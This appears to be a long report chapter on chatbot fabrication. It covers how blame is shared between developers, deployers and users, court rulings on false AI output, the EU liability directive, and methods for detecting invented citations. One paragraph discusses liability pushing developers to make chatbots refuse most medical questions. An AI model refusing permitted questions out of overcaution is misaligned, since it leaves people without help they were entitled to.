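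The failure in development comes before the failure in use, but that doesn't settle who is responsible. If a factory ships a faulty brake and a mechanic fits it without the required inspection, both are at fault. The order matters more when the user has no practical way to check the output, as when an agent reports that it has completed a task and the user can't see the record of its commands.

The evidence that developers' choices affect fabrication is much stronger. On the same factual questions, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave almost three-quarters fewer wrong answers than its o4-mini. Deployers' choices matter too, because a deployer can add retrieval, pick a more cautious model, or tell the model to always answer. The premise is just as true of deployers, which weakens it as a reason to single out development.

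Fabrication shrinks so much from one model to another that it clearly responds to better implementation. It is therefore not a failure of design, a stage Li and colleagues reserve for problems that better implementation can't address. Someone might object that developers can reduce fabrication but never remove it. But the proofs that hallucination is inevitable don't show that better implementation can't address it, because they don't allow a model to abstain.

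Some related cases are better described as failures of design. A chatbot that repeats the fake papers on bixonimania has a problem with its data, which Li and colleagues count under design. A product also has a design problem if its makers require it to always give an answer, even though testing cannot supply the facts it lacks. A deployer makes a design decision, too, when it uses a generative model for a task where even one fabrication in 10,000 answers would be intolerable.

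### Who can best prevent the harm

The third premise is the hardest to apply. Lawyers and economists use a similar idea when they ask which party could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and a user catches 20% of its errors. The user is then misled by 8% of its answers. If the developer halves the error rate, that falls to 4%. To get the same result by checking alone, the user would have to catch 60% of the original model's errors.

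Improving a model also benefits every user at once, whereas each user has to learn to check its output and keep doing so. For the general public, preventing fabrication during development therefore seems to take far less effort than relying on users to catch it.

A lawyer may be able to prevent the harm more easily than the developer can. A lawyer with a research subscription can look up a citation in a minute or two and needs to check only the suggestions that will go into the brief, while the developer would have to make all 30 of the chatbot's suggestions reliable. The premise therefore supports blaming development in the tenant's case, but it gives at least as much reason to blame use as development when a lawyer such as Zachariah Crabill files invented cases.

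It also assumes that each failure belongs to a single stage. Li and colleagues gave the court cases labels from two stages, hallucination and improper use, and wrote that both were necessary for the harm. If so, preventing either one would have prevented the harm, and causation alone gives no reason to choose between them.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend basic AI literacy for the public, citing a Canadian lawyer who filed invented cases in a divorce and said she hadn't realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate. Although they class hallucination as a failure of development, their main proposal for dealing with the court cases is to educate users. These positions are consistent, but the remedy may be weak, since most of the users whom Ryser and colleagues surveyed already knew about hallucinations.

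### The case for release and the case for use

Fabrication looks like a failure of release if nobody gave users the information they needed. Li and colleagues define a lack of transparency as a developer's failure to explain a system's accuracy or other performance in terms users can understand. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes hardly meets that standard, because the tenant can't learn from it that invented cases are a known problem, or how common they are for obscure points of housing law. If developers have measured these rates, they could publish them by topic.

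The coders found a lack of transparency in only three incidents. This is probably an undercount, because news reports usually describe what a chatbot wrote and what happened next, but seldom what its maker had disclosed. Developers would also struggle to call legal research an unanticipated use, given the publicity around *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023.

The best argument for blaming use is that only the user knows what an answer is for. A novelist might have a use for an invented legal precedent that would be ruinous in a court filing. Weidinger and colleagues accept that nobody can test a general-purpose system for every application and every group of users. The user also benefits from a quick, cheap answer. Li and colleagues describe a familiar form of accountability in which people who choose to benefit from a technology also take on its risks. Direct users fit that description much better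 than victims of deepfakes.

This argument is convincing when applied to people whose job includes checking, but much less so when applied to Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT whether his theory was real but couldn't judge the replies. Users can fairly take on a risk only if they have some idea of its size and some way to reduce it.

"Development and evaluation" is therefore a good label for the production of false content. It is less accurate for the harm, which usually takes a failure by a maker and a failure to check. More of the responsibility shifts to the user as the user's expertise and professional duties increase. The choice of label still matters, because each one implies different work:

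| Fabrication as a failure of | Developers should | Deployers should | Users should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Clean the training data, and build products that look up facts | Keep generative models out of tasks that can't tolerate an invention | Use other sources for those tasks |
| Development and evaluation | Reward abstention and measure fabrication before release | Compare models' error rates on their own customers' questions | Report the errors they find |
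| Release | Publish error rates by topic in plain language | Show the relevant rate next to the answer | Check more where the rate is high |
| Use | Explain the system's limits | Train staff and require checks | Verify each item before acting on it or passing it on |

Most of these measures are compatible, but people may use one label as a reason to neglect the rest of the table. A company that sees fabrication only as misuse has little reason to measure it, and a lawyer who sees it only as the developer's problem will stop looking up cases.

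### An airline and its chatbot

Courts can often divide a loss between the parties. If a user loses $100,000 and a judge finds the user 30% at fault, many legal systems would let the user recover the other $70,000. But the user first has to persuade the court that the company owed them anything.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the best-known decision on a company's chatbot. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a refund.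 An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation. He found that Moffatt had proved all five elements of that claim: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that reliance caused a loss.

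Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the company's own website as a separate legal entity. The airline also argued that the correct rule was available on another page. Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another. In this section's terms, he refused to treat Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot as a failure of use.

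Moffatt received C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The damages were probably C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$10 more than the total Rivers used.

The Air Canada case may not have involved fabrication. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and Mondaq's *A word of caution company liable for misrepresentations made by chatbot* raises the possibility that it followed rules and gave prewritten replies. The conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee wrote the reply, the mistake was an ordinary human error. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) nevertheless presents the decision as the leading example of liability for hallucinations.

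Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, because he held that it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. However, the decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that it came from a tribunal rather than a court. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline.

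### Warnings and disclaimers in later rulings

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. The link was therefore fabricated. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court rejected this and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". Google said it planned to appeal, according to the Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

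The publishers were third parties, so the ruling doesn't establish what Google would owe a user who lost money by believing a summary. But the court did reject the argument that a careful reader could have discovered the error. Heaton also cites an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be responsible for their mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to excuse it for using software.

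The comparison works well for Google, which built both the model and the product. It is harsher on a small firm that rents a model and can't retrain it. But the firm can still test the model, restrict its topics or switch suppliers, and its customers can't do any of these things.

An American court gave more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its answer falsely stated that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, citing the company's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim.

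| Situation | Who was harmed | Who bore the loss | "The user should have checked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer files invented cases | The lawyer, often the client | The lawyer, often the client too | Accepted, as a professional duty |
| Moffatt's flights | Customer | Deployer | Rejected |
| Munich publishers | Third parties | Google, as developer and deployer | Rejected |
| Walters | Third party | Walters | Largely accepted, because of the warnings |

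The cases come from different areas of law in different countries, so they don't establish a single rule. Warnings seem to matter more when the reader knows the product is a general chatbot than when a company presents the answer as its own information.

Companies also try to settle the matter by contract. In its terms of use, OpenAI has told customers not to treat output as their only source of factual information and has capped what it would owe them. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes the customer bear any losses from its AI agent. Such terms can limit a company's liability directly, and they can also serve as a warning that makes it unreasonable to rely on the answer.

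General warnings are hard to defend as a safeguard, given the experiments on overreliance. If a warning barely changes what people believe, a court that treats it as sufficient shifts the loss to users without preventing much of it.

### Suing the developer

In the 2026 lawsuits over medical advice, the users dealt directly with the developer rather than through another company such as an airline. CBS News reports that Scott Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of putting engagement and profit ahead of safety. The first accusation has little to do with fabrication, since advice from an unlicensed practitioner is unlawful even when it is true. The second is much closer to a claim about development, since it suggests that the company's choices produced a model that kept reassuring a sick man.

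The general argument for holding developers responsible is that they know the most about how their models fail and can do the most to change them. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that these companies should be accountable for the real-world harm their chatbots increasingly cause. Developers who aren't liable for errors also have less reason to prefer a model that abstains over one that impresses customers.

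OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT isn't meant to replace doctors is a weak defence on its own. A company that knows people use its product for health questions, and that sells a dedicated health product, can foresee that some will act on the answers. Causation is a more serious problem, because Winters's clots may have begun forming before he followed the alleged advice to rest. It would be unfair to hold a developer responsible for an illness it didn't cause or make worse.

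Liability could also make chatbots too cautious. It would work much like a benchmark's penalty for wrong answers, because each harmful error would cost the developer money, while an unhelpful refusal would usually cost it nothing in court. Developers might respond by refusing most medical questions, including those from people with no doctor to ask. No one knows how much good advice would be lost. Customers leaving for more helpful products would limit the effect somewhat.

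### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though a court may presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), the directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A claim may therefore depend on which version of a chatbot gave the answer.

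The European Union now counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is also liable, regardless of who built the model. Deployers therefore can't avoid liability simply by blaming their supplier.

The sentence in the directive's preamble that could matter most for fabrication states that information is not a product, so the rules don't cover the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case under the old directive about an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

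OpenAI or Google could argue that a false answer is likewise only information. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the software, which generates the false answers, whereas a printing press only reproduces what others have written. This reply seems stronger if the claimant can show that the software has a general tendency to fabricate than if they have only one false answer. No court has yet had a chance to decide the point under the new rules.

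The directive also excludes many of the losses that fabrication causes. Only natural persons can claim, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) sets out, and ActuIA stresses that lost money alone doesn't count. If earlier examples had happened in the EU under the new rules, the results might be:

| Loss | Would the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Winters's embolism | Yes, if he proved a defect and a causal link |
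| Anuraag Gupta's overwritten files | Possibly, if he didn't use them professionally |
| Moffatt's air fare | No, the loss was only money |
| Deloitte's refunded fee | No, Deloitte is a company and the loss was only money |
| The tenant's lost court case | Probably not |

Where the directive does apply, a company can't use its terms to exclude liability towards an injured person. A court may still reduce the compensation if that person's own carelessness contributed to the harm, and a warning on the screen might affect what safety the public was entitled to expect. The directive therefore leaves some room for the argument that users should check the output.

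Member states have to write these rules into national law, and some are late. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One is the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were split in October over whether to revive such rules. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, saying nobody would call that innovative.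 For now, a tenant in Vienna who lost a case because of an invented precedent would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence, which the new directive still allows.

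## Detecting fabrication by checking sources

A fabrication does less harm if someone finds it before the user relies on it. The most direct way to find one is to compare the answer with a source the checker already trusts, such as a database of court decisions. A lawyer can do this by hand, and software can now do much of it.

Suppose the tenant's chatbot wrote:

> In *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* (1987), an appeals court let a tenant withhold rent over broken heating. The judge wrote that "a home without heat is half a home". *Javins v. First National Realty Corp.* (1970) also lets tenants withhold the whole rent whenever the heating fails. You have a strong case.

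A checking program works through such an answer in five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Set aside anything that no source could settle, such as "You have a strong case".
3. Search the trusted source for evidence on each remaining claim.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score or a warning.

The tenant's answer might produce these verdicts:

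| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A case called *Brandt v. Kessel Properties* exists | No match in the database | Unsettled |
| An appeals court decided *Brandt* in 1987 | None | Unsettled |
| *Brandt* let a tenant withhold rent over broken heating | None | Unsettled |
| The judge in *Brandt* wrote "a home without heat is half a home" | No opinion in the database contains the words | Unsettled |
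| *Javins* dates from 1970 | The published opinion | Supported |
| *Javins* lets tenants withhold the whole rent whenever the heating fails | The opinion leaves the court to decide how much of the rent, if any, the tenant may keep back | Contradicted |

If the program warned only about contradicted claims, it would flag the sentence about *Javins* but miss everything about *Brandt*, because no document contradicts a case that doesn't exist. If it also warned about unsettled claims, it would flag the claims about *Brandt*, but also every true claim that the database doesn't cover.

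### How the steps go wrong

Splitting has to preserve the meaning. If the program shortens the last claim to "*Javins* lets tenants withhold rent", a false statement becomes roughly true and passes the check. The number of claims also depends on how much detail the chatbot gave. One invented case produced four unsettled claims here, but would have produced only one if the chatbot had given just its name.

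Setting aside opinions is reasonable, since no database can settle whether a case is strong. But the opinion that the tenant's case is strong depends on *Brandt*, and it may be what persuades the tenant to file. A warning that covers only the checked claims could leave the tenant just as confident.

The method grew out of research on fact verification, in which software checked single sentences written by people against Wikipedia. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied it to long answers from language models. They split each answer into claims and scored it by the share that a chosen source supports. If the source supports $s$ of an answer's $n$ claims, the score is

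$$f=\frac{s}{n}$$

The tenant's answer would score 1/6, or about 17%, because only the date of *Javins* has support. A model's score is the average over its answers, excluding abstentions. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT at the time scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, scored 71.5%. Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose estimates came within 2% of the human scores. Individual verdicts could still be wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

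An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In seven cases, the evidence against the claim was mostly its absence from Wikipedia, which would probably have included it if it were true. In three more, the freelancers had made a mistake, and in one, Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong.

*FActScore* uses biographies because its formula assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Legal questions violate all three, because lawyers argue about what a decision supports, one invented precedent can matter more than ten correct dates, and a complete database contains both the overturned decision and the one that overturned it.

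The way a program combines its verdicts can change the result enormously. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. They used 149 questions on the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and 168 on a civil code in French, and counted any contradicted or unsettled claim as hallucinated:

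| System | Law | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best, using GPT-5 | GDPR | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Best, using GPT-5 | Civil code | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| Worst, using Llama 3.1 8B | GDPR | 9.5% | 48.3% |
| Worst, using Llama 3.1 8B | Civil code | 17.9% | 45.8% |

The two figures for GPT-5 on the GDPR are consistent. If each of $n$ claims independently has a chance $r$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is $1-(1-r)^n$. An average answer contained about 18 claims, so an error rate of 1.5% per claim would put at least one error in about 24% of answers. The per-answer rate matters more to a user who relies on the whole answer, and the per-claim rate to someone who uses a single sentence from it.

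Counting only contradicted claims lowers the GDPR figure from 20.1% of answers to 10.7%, but raises the civil code figure from 8.3% to 16.6%. The increase should be impossible, because every contradicted claim also counts under the broader rule. A different program may have produced the stricter labels, in which case the choice of judge affects the results as much as the choice of rule. Heydari and Alavi describe a 2025 study that found four types of bias in models used as judges.

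### Existence, quotation and support

Checking a citation means finding out whether the source exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether it supports the statement. A program that checks only whether the source exists will miss many errors. For *Valve v. Rothschild*, a November 2025 case, Charlotin lists three fabricated authorities, six false quotations, two misrepresented decisions and one overturned decision. A search by case name would have exposed only the three fabricated authorities.

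Checking whether a source exists is the easiest part to automate because a program can compare each field of the citation with a record. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a typical design for scientific papers. A language model extracts the title, authors, venue and year. The program then searches an index of more than 200 million papers for the closest match and scores how well each field agrees.

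A citation's fields must also match one another. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, cited as "995 F.2d 348". The decision at that volume and page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a program that looked up only the volume and page would approve the citation.

To check a quotation, a program needs the full text of the source, which it mostly just searches for the quoted words. It has to allow for legitimate changes, such as an ellipsis or a bracketed word, without accepting a changed verb. Fabricated quotations from real cases are therefore fairly easy to catch when the opinion is freely available, and very hard when it isn't.

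To check whether a source supports a claim, the program has to understand the source. A judicial opinion describes the losing side's arguments, earlier rulings and hypothetical cases, so a sentence that appears to support the tenant may state an argument that the court went on to reject. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the current status of the decision. *Javins*, for instance, is binding law in the District of Columbia. A tenant elsewhere could cite it accurately, but a local court wouldn't have to follow it.

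### When the search finds nothing

A source may exist even if a user can't find it. It may be too recent, too obscure or behind a paywall, or the user may have misspelled its title. This is a serious problem for people like the tenant, who depend on free databases.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models flag correct citations as hallucinated when a database lookup fails. Their test included 132 correct citations to court decisions that a lookup in CourtListener, a free American database, couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better largely because it then searched elsewhere and confirmed 40 of the citations.

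A program can make fewer false accusations if it can label a citation as unresolved. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) searched two scholarly databases and labelled each citation existing, fabricated or unresolved. In a sample of 100 citations that people also checked, 97% of the "existing" labels and 88% of the "fabricated" labels were right, so about one in eight "fabricated" labels was still wrong. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which concerns student dissertations, recommends that a person review every reference that fails the check before anyone rejects it.

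Finding a match doesn't prove much if the source itself contains fabrications. Westlaw and Lexis both briefly held the text of the invented *Varghese* opinion, and a search for bixonimania would have found two preprints. UNC Law Library reports that the two legal databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same reference. A user who followed the link would reach a real decision and might not notice that the name was different.

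### Results for citation checkers

Most references in real documents are genuine, so even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm the useful warnings. If a share $\pi$ of references is fabricated, and a checker flags a share $d$ of the fabrications and a share $f$ of the genuine references, the share of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured $d$ and $f$ for a range of checkers, using 2,526 references to machine learning papers. The set included invented papers and real papers with altered details. The last two columns apply their rates to 1,000 references of which 20 are bad, the 2% share that they consider realistic for a conference:

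| Checker | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the paper's DOI, a permanent identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 18 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, free to use a lookup tool | 99.0% | 43.1% | 20 | 422 |
| Lookup program first, Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99.0% | 3.7% | 20 | 36 |

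Giving Sonnet a lookup tool made its false alarms far more common. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to flag a reference as soon as one search returned nothing, even though each database covers only part of the literature. They recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details conflict with a record. The two-stage checker in the last row works much better, but they developed its lookup program themselves, alongside the test, and treat its result as an upper limit.

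Several models also flagged papers that came out after their training. GPT-5.1 flagged 41.1% of good references in the main test and 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025. A checker like that would be least reliable on the newest research, which authors are especially likely to cite.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a bad reference. Few people would call a reference fabricated because it lists a real paper under the wrong conference. *CiteCheck* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) labels each citation as exact, a minor mismatch or a major mismatch. That seems more useful to an editor than a yes-or-no verdict, because an editor would correct the wrong conference but might reject a manuscript over an invented paper.

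For court documents, Liu and colleagues built a test from 1,300 passages. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided. They then gave several models a set of search tools and up to 30 steps per passage. On 390 test passages, GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors:

| Kind of error | Share GPT-5 found |
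|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist, or name and reference that don't match | Over 80% |
| Quotation with one or two words changed | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented decision | 83.2% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% |

Page numbers were hardest mainly because the free databases often lack them. GPT-5's success with misrepresented decisions is more surprising, but it raised many false alarms, with only 40.8% of its flags matching a known error. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors. A lawyer checking a short brief would probably prefer GPT-5, while a court clerk with hundreds of filings might prefer Claude Code.

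These rates may not carry over to real filings. The researchers created nonexistent cases by using series of law reports that don't exist, whereas a chatbot is more likely to combine an invented case with a real series. Of the 300 statements by language models, 258 were false, so a checker that flagged everything would do well on that part. However, the agents also found more than ten genuine mistakes made by the people who wrote the old briefs.

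Length is another obstacle. The typical passage contained two citations, and GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps. It ran out of steps on 29.5% of the passages. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations.

### Why giving the model documents doesn't end fabrication

Retrieval uses the trusted source earlier, by giving the model documents before it writes. Legal publishers once advertised this as a solution to fabrication. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested the claim with 202 questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal or cited nothing for its main points.

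| Tool | Test dates | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March to 22 April 2024 | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 22 March to 22 April 2024 | About 20% | 62% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 23 to 27 May 2024 | About 42% | 25% | About 33% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But the two Thomson Reuters tools answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), gives the same range of 17% to 33%.

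Many of these errors were misrepresentations rather than fabrications. Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule in *Robers v. United States* when the court had held the opposite. But the same tool also made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The search had probably matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname.

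Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the retrieved documents to find the causes of hallucinations. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of those from Westlaw's tool. A program that checks an answer only against the retrieved documents can catch a misreading, but it will pass a faithful summary of the wrong documents.

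Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote the statement first and then suppressed citations to decisions marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't show how often lawyers received false answers in ordinary use. The products have also changed. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI soon after the test and introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025. Thomson Reuters released the version of CoCounsel now on Westlaw in August 2025, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) describes the study as outdated and legal tools as much better now, though not free of hallucinations.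 The vendors have also become more cautious. LexisNexis, for example, changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" to "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations".

The newer evidence is mixed. Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 research questions in 2025. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that all four scored within four points of each other. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the test included none of the market leaders. The false quotations in *Farris* came from CoCounsel, so such errors still happen, though one case can't show how often.

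*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) did test Westlaw and Lexis, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. These figures measure accuracy, not fabrication, and the researchers had to cut the background information to fit Westlaw's limit of 300 characters per question. Neither study repeats the 2024 test, so neither gives a current figure to compare with the 17% to 33% found then.

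Afane and colleagues also found omissions in their own trusted source, a compilation that government lawyers take more than six months to produce. A research tool called STARA had apparently given 181 false yes answers, but when the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 were correct and the compilation had missed the provisions. The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers didn't recheck every answer from the commercial tools, but they checked a sample of 47 apparent false yes answers from Westlaw and found that only five were correct.

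## Detecting fabrication without a source

When no source is at hand, other methods can look for signs that the model was guessing, without looking up a case such as *Brandt v. Kessel Properties*. They use the variation between the model's answers, the probability it gave to its own words, or the numbers it computed while writing.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Several answers to one question, and a test of whether two answers mean the same | High |
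| Token probabilities | Access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy | A few more tokens |
| Activation probe | Access to a model's internal numbers, and examples labelled as true or false | Little, once trained |

### Repeated sampling

Suppose someone asks the chatbot the tenant's question ten times, each time in a new conversation. Five answers name *Brandt*, three name a second case and two name a third. A model that had learned a suitable precedent would probably name it nearly every time, so the spread suggests the chatbot is guessing.

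Semantic entropy measures this spread. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023. With Jannik Kossen, they developed it into a detector of confabulation, the arbitrary kind of false answer, in the 2024 *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The method has three steps:

1. Draw several answers, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
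2. Have a second model group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

$$H=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the answers in group $c$. For the tenant's split of 5, 3 and 2:

$$H=-(0.5\ln 0.5+0.3\ln 0.3+0.2\ln 0.2)\approx 1.03\text{ nats}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different answers give the maximum, $\ln 10\approx 2.30$ nats. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten name *Brandt*.

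The full version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. The researchers found that simple counts work about as well, so the method can also be used on closed models that provide text but not token probabilities.

Grouping answers by meaning prevents many false warnings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a measure based on exact wording would count them as disagreement. Grouping can also be too strict. The researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only the year. The software put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

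Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691.

Long answers are harder to check this way, because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts. The researchers therefore split each biography into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and asked each question three more times. For the tenant's answer, one question might be "In what year was *Brandt* decided?" This method detected false claims in GPT-4's biographies better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But checking six claims with two questions each would require 36 more answers.

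### Fewer answers and better comparisons

Ten answers can easily miss some of the meanings a model might produce. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual count-based estimate is therefore too low on average. They correct it with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of those groups contain a single answer, a simple estimate of the true number of meanings is

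$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

For ten answers in five groups, three of which contain only one answer, this gives $50/7$, or about seven meanings. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another based on how similar the answers are. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, their correction reduced the mean squared error from 2.04 to 0.73, using an estimate from 100 answers as the true value. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) reports that a related correction helps most when there are very few answers.

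The test of whether two answers mean the same thing may be a bigger weakness. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested common tools for this on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. A general tool for comparing sentences gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as "Paris" and "Madrid". A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length.

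Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement for the step that compares answers, using Llama 3.1 8B's answers to factual questions. They treated two correct answers to the same question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. The replacement raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 and cut the comparison time from about 1.2 seconds per question to 0.03. The gain over the original method may be smaller, because the *Nature* paper compared answers using GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with people's.

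Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups, which avoids a strict decision. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the extra computation for sampling repeated answers at 5 to 10 times that of a single answer. It also describes a 2024 method by Kossen and colleagues that avoids this sampling by predicting semantic entropy from one pass through the model.

None of these changes helps if the answers hardly vary. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even when they are uncertain. Most chatbots use such models, so a low score is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears.

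### Confidence

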